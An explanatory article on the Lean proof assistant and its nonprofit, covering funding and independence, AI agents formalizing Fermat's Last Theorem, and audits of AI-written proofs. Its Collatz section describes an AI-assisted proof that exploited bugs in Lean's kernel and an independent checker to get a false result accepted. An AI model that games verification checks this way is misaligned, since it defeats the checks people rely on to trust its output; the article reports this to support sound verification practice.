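# The Lean FRO: the Lean theorem prover and formal verification for AI

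## Lean and the organization that maintains it

The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) is a nonprofit that develops Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write proofs that a machine checks step by step. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and Sebastian Ullrich, who joined the work as a student, founded the organization in July 2023 with Convergent Research, an incubator for scientific nonprofits. Mathematicians use Lean for formalization, which means writing statements and their proofs in a language that a proof assistant can check. Engineers use it for formal verification, which means proving that a program or system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Lean's editor extensions had been installed more than 250,000 times, according to slides from June (Lean, 2026).

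AI developers have also adopted Lean. According to the timeline in Lean FRO's *About*, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and Aristotle, from the startup Harmonic, won gold with it a year later. A language model can write a fluent proof with a gap that a human referee may take weeks to find. If the model has to write the proof in Lean, the gap produces an error message.

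### How Lean checks a proof

In most programming languages, a type restricts what a value can be, such as an integer or a list of strings. Lean extends this idea to logic. A proposition is a type, and its proofs are the values, or "terms", of that type, so proving a theorem means constructing a term of the right type. *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean* (de Moura, 2026) gives a small example. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k, so a proof that 3 is odd is a pair consisting of the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2·1 + 1. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A complete proof of any length is a single data object, called the proof term, which a machine can check much as a compiler checks a program for type errors.

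Hardly anyone writes proof terms by hand. The user states a theorem and then gives a series of tactics, commands that search for a proof or part of one. One tactic might simplify the goal and another might split it into cases, while the editor displays what is left to prove. The elaborator, the part of Lean that turns what a user writes into full terms, runs the tactics and fills in everything the user left implicit. The kernel, a small program, then accepts or rejects the finished term. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the kernel does not have to fill in missing pieces itself, and Lean does not add a new definition until the kernel has accepted it. In *Creator of Lean*, an interview in The Peterman Post, de Moura put a fast kernel at about 5,000 lines of code, which is short enough for outsiders to write their own, as several have done.

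Lean usually catches mistakes before a proof reaches the kernel. For example, the sum of two odd numbers 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 is 2(a + b + 1), which is even. If a user mistakenly gives a + b as half of the sum, the tactic that does the algebra cannot prove that the two sides are equal, and Lean prints the equation it could not prove.

### One theorem, by hand and by machine

Consider the claim that no integers x and y satisfy both 27 ≤ 11x + 13y ≤ 45 and −10 ≤ 7x − 9y ≤ 4. In Lean the statement and its proof fit in a few lines:

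```lean
theorem no_solution (x y : Int)
    (h1 : 27 ≤ 11*x + 13*y) (h2 : 11*x + 13*y ≤ 45)
    (h3 : -10 ≤ 7*x - 9*y) (h4 : 7*x - 9*y ≤ 4) : False := by
  grind
```

The hypotheses h1 to h4 are the four inequalities. `False` is a proposition with no proof, so a function that turns h1 to h4 into a proof of `False` shows that the inequalities cannot all hold. The last line calls the `grind` tactic to find that function.

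The fractional values x = y = 1.5 satisfy all four inequalities, giving 11x + 13y = 36 and 7x − 9y = −3. Any proof must therefore use the fact that x and y are whole numbers, and some software has failed to do this. The same problem appears as the "omega nightmare" in *Micromega*, a chapter of the manual for Rocq, another proof assistant, as an example that the older tactic omega does not solve.

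By hand, the way in is to eliminate y. Multiply the first pair of inequalities by 9 and the other pair by 13:

243 ≤ 99x + 117y ≤ 405

−130 ≤ 91x − 117y ≤ 52

Adding these cancels y and leaves 113 ≤ 190x ≤ 457, so x lies between about 0.59 and 2.41. Since x is an integer, it must be 1 or 2.

- If x = 1, then 16 ≤ 13y ≤ 34, and only y = 2 fits. But 7x − 9y is then 7 − 18 = −11, one below the lower limit.
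- If x = 2, then 5 ≤ 13y ≤ 23, and only y = 1 fits. But 7x − 9y is then 14 − 9 = 5, one above the upper limit.

Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO and de Moura wrote grind, which proves the theorem without such hints. It borrows techniques from SMT solvers, programs that decide automatically whether a set of constraints has a solution. It always works by contradiction, assuming that the theorem is false and looking for an impossibility. *The grind tactic*, in the Lean Language Reference, compares its working memory to a whiteboard where several engines write facts that all of them can use. One engine tracks equalities, so that once a = b is on the board, f(a) = f(b) follows for any function f. Another finds library theorems whose pattern matches terms on the board. Others split the problem into cases or solve equations.

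The solver for linear integer arithmetic handles the inequalities above. It tries to build a counterexample by assigning integer values to the variables one at a time. If no value works for the next variable, the solver derives a new constraint from the existing ones that rules out the earlier choice, then tries again. The Lean Language Reference's *Linear Integer Arithmetic* gives an example in which 3 must divide 3y + x + 1 and the solver has set x = 1. Then 3 must divide 3y + 2, which is impossible for any integer y. The solver therefore adds the constraint that 3 must divide x + 1 and picks another x. If the constraints rule out every choice, no counterexample exists and the theorem holds.

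According to Lean's *Init.Grind.Tactics*, this search is complete for linear integer arithmetic, meaning that it settles every such problem unless a step limit stops it first. Users can tell the solver to accept fractions, which narrows the search. That setting would be unsuitable for the example here, because the solver could stop at a point such as (1.5, 1.5) and report failure.

Beyond arithmetic, grind relies on hand-tuned rules of thumb to decide which theorems to apply and where to split cases. These rules are hard to improve, and a rule that helps one proof can break another. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) trained four models to predict the right case split, but the predictions were no better than random. They had more success with a lookahead step that runs only after ordinary grind fails, which proved five theorems on which grind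 otherwise ran out of time. Problems that need thousands of case splits, such as a large Sudoku in Boolean form, are too large for grind, and its developers recommend a different tactic for some of them.

Users don't have to trust grind, because it produces an ordinary proof term that the kernel checks like any other. A bug in grind can waste time or yield a term that the kernel rejects. ammkrn's *Type Checking in Lean 4* states the general rule that a tactic can be arbitrarily complex without adding to the code a user must trust, because it has to deliver a proof in the kernel's language. This rule holds only for proofs that the user exports from Lean and runs through a checker. Someone who only sees Lean report success is also trusting the parser, the elaborator and other parts, and a badly written extension could in principle add an unchecked fact to Lean's environment.

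### From research project to product

De Moura began building Z3, an SMT solver, at Microsoft Research in 2006, and it became a standard tool for finding software bugs. Z3 users submit a problem and wait, with much less control than Lean gives them. When the property they wanted to prove was not simple, users would complain that they knew the proof and could not see why Z3 failed to find it. De Moura started Lean in 2013 so that people could supply the proof steps themselves and still automate the tedious parts.

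In *From SMT Solvers to Lean and the Future of Automated Reasoning* (2026), de Moura told Gigante that the 2015 version of Lean had perhaps thirty users, and that at Microsoft "it was just me working alone there." For several years, Ullrich was the only other person adding code. Because he had so little help, de Moura made Lean easy to extend, so that users could build what they needed without asking. In 2017, the year of Lean 3, mathematicians used this flexibility to begin Mathlib, the community's human-reviewed library of mathematics in Lean.

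In 2018 the developers started again with Lean 4, which broke compatibility with Lean 3. About 90 percent of Lean 4's code is written in Lean, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*. The incompatibility seemed harmless when Mathlib had 40,000 lines, few enough to rewrite from scratch if necessary. But Mathlib kept growing on Lean 3, and it had passed a million lines by the time Lean 4 was ready. Volunteers finished porting it to Lean 4 in 2023.

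The rewrite illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of an academic project. Two people could spend years on a better design and write papers about it, but their users needed documentation, a package registry and bug fixes within the week, and doctoral students get little credit for that work. "Before the FRO, it was a research project," de Moura says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. He adds that people began to expect a better product as the community grew, and that the work would have been impossible without outside money.

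Convergent Research proposed a focused research organization for Lean in the autumn of 2021, a week after the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a center devoted to Lean. A focused research organization is a time-limited nonprofit team, run like a startup, that builds a public good for science. Ullrich completed a doctorate on Lean 4 in 2023, and the two developers launched the Lean FRO that July. The organization hired 11 people in its first year and had a team of 20 by February 2026.

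### Who pays

Philanthropists funded the Lean FRO's first years. Simons Foundation International gave $5 million, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin also backed the launch. In its review of Year 1, the Lean FRO thanked them and Founders Pledge without giving amounts. In July 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, pledged another $5 million, partly to make Lean usable with more natural language. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* also announced $5 million from Gerko for Mathlib. That money went to the Mathlib Initiative, a separate body that began work in September 2025 under Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit.

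Companies that depend on Lean began donating later. In February 2026 the startup Harmonic announced a first gift of $300,000. *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* calls Lean's verification system the backbone of Harmonic's mission, which makes the sum look modest. Amazon followed in July 2026 with the largest single donation in the organization's history, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. The announcement described the support as substantial and long-term but disclosed no amount. Two earlier donors had given $5 million each, so Amazon's gift must be larger.

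### Promises and deliveries

The Lean FRO publishes its plans, so readers can compare them with the results. In Year 1 it launched Reservoir, a registry of Lean packages, and built Verso, a tool for writing documentation. The reference manual was unfinished, and the organization admitted that it should have responded faster to new users' problems. It also planned to replace one of its five measures of success, the "overhead factor", because nobody could calculate it reliably.

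The Lean FRO promised to deliver the manual, grind and, if staff time allowed, a new code generator (the part of the compiler that produces executable code) in the year to July 2025. The timeline lists the release of grind and the new compiler in August 2025, so both arrived roughly on schedule. The manual also went online, although the edition for Lean 4.25 was still labeled "public preview".

Year 3 went less smoothly. The Lean FRO wanted a release candidate for version 1.0 of the standard library, the basic data types and functions that come with the language, by July 2026. It also promised a code formatter, a new notation for step-by-step programs, and compiled code that stores short-lived objects more efficiently, on the stack. The next plan includes all four goals again. In September 2026 the Lean FRO was still aiming to bring the basic parts of the library "close to stabilization",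 ship the formatter and complete the notation. It would design the compiler changes first and leave implementation until early 2027.

By then the organization was also running three AI projects that the Year 3 roadmap does not mention, and some of the effort had evidently gone to them. Tau Ceti is a library of mathematics by AI authors. Hex is a set of algebra programs for which people write the specifications and AI agents write the code and the proofs. Palomar is a public registry of results that Lean has checked. The September plan covers six months instead of a year because the organization considers the field to be changing too quickly for a longer plan.

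Under the same plan, the Lean FRO will not build a debugger for now, although users keep asking for one. A debugger lets a programmer pause a running program and look inside it. The Lean FRO argues that AI agents already isolate bugs well and keep getting better at it, so a debugger would occupy scarce compiler engineers with something that "matters less every month." This relies on further AI progress, but is probably sensible for a team of this size. If that progress falls short, people who write large programs in Lean will lose the most. They are a smaller group than the mathematicians, but the organization is trying hard to attract them.

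Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* describes the organization's five-year mission, which would end in mid-2028. According to the Simons Foundation, the organization will then disband and give way to a nonprofit foundation like those behind the Rust programming language and the Linux operating system. The plan that runs to February 2027 contains no step toward this transition. A permanent foundation will need income every year, but one-off gifts have supplied most of the money so far, so a long-term donor will matter a good deal.

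### Amazon and the question of independence

In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) argues that a vendor has a conflict of interest if it supplies both an AI and the software that verifies the AI's output, and that the verification platform must therefore be "open source and controlled by no single vendor."

Yet one vendor, Amazon, has several ties to Lean. De Moura is a senior principal applied scientist at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and serves as the Lean FRO's Chief Architect "in his spare time", according to Convergent Research's *Leonardo de Moura*. He also sits on the board. An older Lean FRO page, which may no longer be current, lists two other directors, Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research and Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon, and five strategic advisers, of whom two worked for AWS and one for Google. The largest gift in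 the organization's history came from a company that sells AI agents and uses Lean to verify the limits on what they may do. Together, these ties start to resemble the arrangement that de Moura warns against.

Computer Weekly asked why Lean's development should sit outside AWS. De Moura answered that an independent nonprofit keeps the worldwide community of contributors growing. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, added that open development lets users and auditors inspect the tools. Neither answer fully addresses the worry about Amazon's control, but the project's structure partly does. Lean is open source, so anyone may copy the code and continue developing it without the Lean FRO. The organization is a nonprofit, and an Amazon employee holds one of the three board seats on the published list. Outsiders have also written proof checkers that Amazon does not run.

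These protections are strong for correctness but much weaker for priorities. If Amazon or anyone else wanted Lean to certify a false theorem, the proof would have to pass kernels that other people wrote in other programming languages and that any skeptic can download. But whoever directs the 20 engineers decides how much of their time goes to mathematics and how much to verifying commercial software, and independent checkers can't prevent a bad decision about that. A rival that disliked the choice could copy the code, but it would need a comparable team to maintain it.

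So far, the Lean FRO's plans show no obvious shift toward Amazon's interests. Software verification was on its agenda well before Amazon's gift, and the opening pages of its September 2026 roadmap are still about tools for mathematicians and teachers. Mathlib, which would be the hardest thing for a competitor to Lean to replace, has its own maintainers and, since 2025, its own funding.

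## Fermat's Last Theorem formalized by AI

In August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any integer n greater than 2. The company announced the result on September 4 as the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. By comparison, Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, has about 2.5 million lines from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

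Mathematicians already accepted the theorem. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in a margin around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. But that proof was hard to check. A reviewer found a gap in the version Wiles presented in 1993, and he needed a year to close it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a human project to formalize the theorem in Lean since 2024. Its funding runs until September 2029, and the funded phase aims only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

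### What the agents had to prove

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* outlines the argument, which follows Wiles and his former student Richard Taylor. The proof only needs to rule out solutions for prime exponents p of 5 or more, because mathematicians settled the exponents 3 and 4 long ago. A solution to aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for such a p would define a Frey curve, y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), and the proof shows that no such curve can exist.

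Wiles's part of the argument shows that the curve is modular. This means the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function, determine how many solutions the curve's equation has modulo almost every prime. A theorem of Barry Mazur rules out a degenerate case. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then replaces the modular form with a much simpler one, of "weight 2 and level 2". No such form exists, so Fermat's equation has no solution.

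Mathlib lacked many of the objects in this argument, including modular curves and their Jacobians, so the agents built them first. They also adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and an earlier project.

### Eleven days

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University builds tools for formalization, wanted to see how far Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could get. The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively.

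They succeeded on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng built with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab where Peng and Chen work, describes it as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Each "card" in the tree holds one theorem statement. An agent can prove a card by assuming the statements on the cards below it and leaving those for other agents to prove. Dozens of agents could therefore work at once without keeping the whole argument in memory. The platform also stored a plain-language description of every statement so that agents could find and reuse one another's results.

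People occasionally set priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents usually reviewed each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them, since a false one could waste days of work. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a lemma because an argument for it seemed sound, and another agent refuted it by computing a counterexample.

The agents greatly overestimated how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. The run used about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a model writes. The final theorem depends on 29,511 other theorems that the agents proved.

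### Training against a checker

AI developers chose Lean because it automatically checks every attempted proof. They can therefore reward a model during training for each proof that passes. After training, the same check lets a system make a thousand attempts at a theorem and show the user only one that works.

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard in 2024, showed how well this could work. DeepMind described its training in *Nature* in November 2025. In outline, the loop runs as follows:

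1. A language model translates a large stock of ordinary mathematics problems into Lean statements.
2. A neural network reads the current goal and proposes tactics.
3. Lean runs each tactic and returns either the goals that remain or an error, and a search program follows the most promising branches.
4. When a branch has no goals left, the system has a proof. Training then makes the network more likely to choose the steps that led there.
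5. The improved network tries the problems again and solves some that it could not solve before.

The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* summarizes this approach as "neural search proposes, the kernel disposes." A bad translation in the first step does little harm, since the system still learns from proving the wrong statement. The same mistake would be serious in a published result, so people translated the olympiad problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a separate DeepMind system solved the geometry problem. Some solutions took up to three days, far longer than the contestants had.

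Unlike AlphaProof, which was specialized, the model behind the Fermat proof was a general-purpose one, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Such models learn to write software by running code, reading the errors and trying again, and this skill carries over to Lean because Lean is a programming language. They can also read a paper and plan a proof, which AlphaProof could not do.

Hales describes how quickly this approach spread. In September 2025 the startup Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem, with people helping whenever the AI got stuck. By March 2026 its system had formalized the proof of the densest sphere packing in 24 dimensions, in about 500,000 lines. Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packings in three dimensions, was about as long and took about 20 work-years. Rammal, Patel and colleagues at Meta then used AI agents to turn 26 textbooks into a library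 of more than 45,000 Lean declarations.

Smaller formalization projects no longer need a lab's budget. Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days, using three personal Claude subscriptions.

### Buzzard's four questions

With so much AI-written Lean in circulation, readers need a way to judge it. Buzzard proposes four questions in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, which axioms does it use, and does a second checker accept the proof?

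For the first question, Buzzard gives a misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles without complaint. With the variables renamed, it amounts to this:

```lean
def FermatMisstated : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The Lean statement of the theorem has to require positive numbers, because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0. Without that requirement, the statement is false: if x = y = z = 0 and n = 3, both sides of xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ equal 0. Excluding only that case would not be enough, because x = 0 and y = z = 1 is also a counterexample.

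An AI that tried to prove this version would fail, and someone would probably find the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. If the statement accidentally required x, y and z to be less than 0, no natural numbers would qualify and Lean would accept a one-line proof.

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anthropic ran Comparator, a Lean FRO tool, which confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a short reference file that imports only Mathlib. That statement doesn't use the agents' own definitions, such as those of modular curves, so a mistake in one of them could have made the proof harder or impossible but could not have changed what the finished proof establishes.

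Compiling the code was much harder. Buzzard tried to compile the 13 million lines in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete files, but his computer soon ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not make claims about the work until he saw it compile. The company then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory, where the code compiled. A clean build on hardware of that size takes almost six hours, so few mathematicians could repeat the check at home.

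A Lean proof's axioms need checking because Lean lets users declare any statement as an axiom, including the theorem they are supposed to prove. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Most of Mathlib needs at most three standard axioms, including the axiom of choice. The list also shows whether a proof relies on `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning.

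Prove2Me had compiled each card only against the statements of the cards below it, so it had not checked that all the cards worked together. Two cards could each have relied on the other, for example. The team therefore recompiled every card outside the platform and then built the whole tree as a single Lean project. That build fails if the final theorem depends on any axiom other than the three standard ones.

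Lean's own kernel can have bugs, so Anthropic also ran nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, and it accepted every declaration. A separately written program is unlikely to share the kernel's bugs.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

Most AI-written mathematics gets less attention than the Fermat proof, which had a famous statement, a company eager to have it checked and an expert willing to check it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, all from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

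It is unclear how many of these results have Lean code. Buzzard writes that around 45 percent of the papers, or about 325, have it, but later refers to 290 theorems. Both figures could be right, since there are almost twice as many papers as problems and several papers may share one theorem. In its announcement, OpenAI says only that "many of the proofs" have formalizations and that more will follow.

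Counts of complete formalizations are lower. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share at 42 percent, or about 156 if that refers to the 372 problems. *OpenAI et les maths* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports 162 manuscripts whose main result Lean has checked, but this figure may also refer to problems rather than manuscripts, since it is close to 156.

A paper can come with Lean code but no formal proof of its main theorem. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive, but not the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI released the collection while some formalizations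 were incomplete.

Other results are much easier to audit. One of the most important shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they might lie. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which Leech and colleagues observe leaves little room for rigging.

Lean code still seems worth having. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had been checked in Lean, which is good at catching such errors. Buzzard has no reason to believe that the remaining formalizations will fail his tests, but he complains that five weeks after the release, nobody had run those tests systematically.

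### Definitions that nobody has read

In the autumn of 2026 the startup Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem says that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 "sporadic" exceptions. That statement is short, but writing it in Lean takes a lot of code because someone has to define all the groups on the list, and Mathlib does not yet have most of the sporadic ones.

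Axiom's statement therefore uses Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative launched in July 2026. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

Buzzard considers Axiom's successful proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the code for one sporadic group described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to admit extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove. A successful proof would not rule out that mistake, so someone still has to read the 5,600 lines.

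People read new code before it is added to Mathlib. This is slow, and more than 2,600 contributions were waiting in mid-2026. Contributors who use AI must understand everything it wrote. The Fermat proof could not meet Mathlib's standard, and Claude acknowledged this when questioned by Anthropic about two weeks after the run. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are copies of other lines, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. An update to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib changed 26 percent of the proof files. The agents also proved the theorems of Mazur and Ribet only in the cases needed for Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas Mathlib's maintainers want general results.

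Tau Ceti is an attempt to get reusable mathematics from AI without waiting for human reviewers. People decide what the library should contain, and AI systems write the code and review it under rules that people wrote. The rules include checking for mistranslated definitions and statements that are true for trivial reasons. The project's description calls AI-formalized definitions "a priori, untrustworthy". Its maintainers hope that Tau Ceti will earn trust as people build on it, because wrong definitions tend to cause problems when someone tries to prove the expected theorems about them. That seems reasonable for heavily used definitions, but the definition of a sporadic group that appears in only one theorem may never be tested this way.

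### The Palomar registry

Palomar, which the Lean FRO and the mathematics institute ICARM developed, makes these claims easier to inspect. Terence Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced in August that it was open for submissions. An author submits a fixed version of a project with three main parts:

- A short "challenge file" states the results in Lean.
- A "solution module", which can be any length, proves them.
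- A description explains the results in ordinary language.

Comparator checks mechanically that the solution proves exactly what the challenge file states. A language model then judges whether the description matches the formal statement. If both checks succeed, the author can register the result in Palomar's public *Registry of Lean-verified mathematics*, which shows the exact statement, the libraries it uses and the reviewer's comments.

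The registry would quickly expose a case like Lech's conjecture, because the challenge file would contain the corollary rather than the conjecture given in the description. Problems in large definitions are harder to spot, since a short challenge file for the classification theorem could still depend on thousands of unread lines in Tau Ceti. Palomar lets readers filter for results that use only Mathlib, which at least separates them from results whose definitions may need more scrutiny. The language model's verdict can also be wrong, and Tao stresses that the two checks fall well short of human peer review.

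### What remains for people

Tao, Buzzard and Hales all advocate formal proof, but for different reasons. Hales thinks mathematics matters for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization", and formal proof checks every step down to the foundations. Tao is interested partly because formal proof helps people collaborate. As Hartnett explains in a Quanta Magazine excerpt from the book *The Proof in the Code*, people can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine them with confidence. The Fermat run was an extreme example, with dozens of agents that often made mistakes and did not need to trust one another.

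Buzzard told Anthropic that automatic formalization will root out errors in published mathematics and reduce referees' work. It should also greatly reduce the large amount of time experts now spend checking AI-written proofs. He was also impressed that the agents' results were robust enough for later parts of the proof to build on.

People are still needed to decide which theorems are worth proving, choose good definitions and explain why a result is true. Anthropic released the Fermat proof without comments in the code, and hardly anyone will learn number theory from its 13 million lines. The company published a written walk-through separately and says that formal proofs should not replace explanations that people can understand.

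Buzzard's own team is writing a library for people to read and reuse, moving the general parts into Mathlib as it goes. Settling the theorem was never the project's main goal, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*.

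## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence runs 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. Kumar's AI-assisted proof contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the independent checker that Anthropic later ran on its Fermat proof.

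The proof exploited a bug in the kernel. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the problem. The developers pushed a fix one hour later, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). A patched version of Lean is dated the same day.

### What follows from a proof of False

`False` should have no proof. If someone found one, Lean's logic would let them prove any proposition P in one line:

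```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := h.elim
```

This is a proof by cases. To get P from h, one has to handle every possible way of constructing h, and there are none, so nothing remains to prove. A false assumption has a similar effect in ordinary arithmetic. If 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by a − b gives 0 = a − b, so any two numbers a and b are equal.

Kumar's proof therefore revealed nothing about the Collatz conjecture. The same trick would have proved the conjecture as easily as it disproved it.

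### The unchecked parameter

The bug was in the kernel's handling of inductive types, which users define by listing every way to build a value. In this harmless example, a tree consists of a number and a list of smaller trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node (label : Nat) (children : List Tree)
```

`Tree` is a "nested" type because its own definition uses it inside another type, `List`. The kernel makes a private copy of `List` that holds only trees, then treats `Tree` and the copy as two types that refer to each other.

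`List` has one parameter, the type of its entries. Some types have "phantom" parameters, which don't affect the data the type stores. When the kernel copied a type with a phantom parameter, it left out the parameter and never checked what the user had supplied for it. An expression that broke Lean's typing rules could therefore go undetected and lead to a proof of `False`.

Nobody would run into this by accident. The elaborator checks the same parameter and reports the error, so an attacker had to write a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. Lean allows such programs because users need them to write tactics. De Moura calls suggestions to restrict them misguided. An attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or tamper with memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions without help from the elaborator.

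De Moura describes the problem as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. A flaw in the theory would affect even a perfectly written checker, but the theory already required the missing check, and nanoda performed it. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, which is written in Lean, omitted it because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. The Lean Kernel Arena's page on lean4lean describes it as "not really an independent implementation" for this reason.

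### Two bugs in one proof

Nanoda accepted the Collatz proof because of an unrelated mistake. An expression that extracts one field from a structure, such as the first half of a pair, also names the structure's type, and Nanoda did not check that name. Kumar's proof put an expression with a wrong name in the place that the official kernel never inspected, so neither program caught the error.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. The version of nanoda current on July 25 would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available.

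De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs. That is reassuring about honest mistakes, which are very unlikely to hit a flaw in both programs, but less so about an attacker, who can look for one bug in each checker and combine them. The kernel bug made this easy, because the part of a proof that the kernel failed to check could contain almost anything. The release note, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, told users who deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

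### Paulson's criticism

Lawrence Paulson of the University of Cambridge, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design makes such bugs more likely. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a July 30 post on his blog Machine Logic, he argues that Lean puts too much into its kernel and gains little from storing proof terms.

Isabelle follows a design that Robin Milner developed half a century ago. "Theorem" is a protected type, and only the kernel's rules of inference can create values of that type. Once the rules have produced a theorem, the system can discard the proof. The kernel assumes very little, and Isabelle's developers derived the rest from it, including inductive types. To define trees, for example, one describes an operation that takes a set of trees and adds every tree whose children are in the set, then proves that there is a smallest set to which the operation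 adds nothing new. A mistake in these steps makes the construction fail, but it can't introduce a contradiction. Lean's kernel has the rules for inductive types built in, so a mistake in those rules can introduce a contradiction.

Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. He compares storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere. In the Collatz case, independent checking missed the error too.

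His complaint about the kernel seems right, and the Lean developers have partly acted on it. They are simplifying Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. Breitner has also built a tool that constructs every kind of inductive type in Lean from five basic types and proves the expected rules as ordinary theorems. This is close to what Paulson recommends, although the official kernel still has its own rules for inductive types.

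Evidence that has emerged since Paulson wrote counts against his view of independent checkers. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the Lean kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes, which led to six fixes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* classes only three of the six as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness issue. One of the three would have gone undetected even if a user had exported the proof and rechecked it with the official kernel alone, but nanoda would have rejected the false theorem. Paulson could fairly reply that people found these bugs by searching for them, and that nanoda has still not exposed a false proof in circulation.

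In March 2026, an AI-assisted search produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, another proof assistant, according to Tristan Stérin's *In search of falsehood*. Lean's August release lists five soundness bugs, including the one behind the Collatz proof. These counts don't show which system is sounder, because they depend on how hard people looked. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness.

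### Proofs from strangers

The Lean FRO's advice now depends on where a proof comes from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. The check marks in Lean's editor are enough for an honest proof, but the manual recommends Comparator for anything else.

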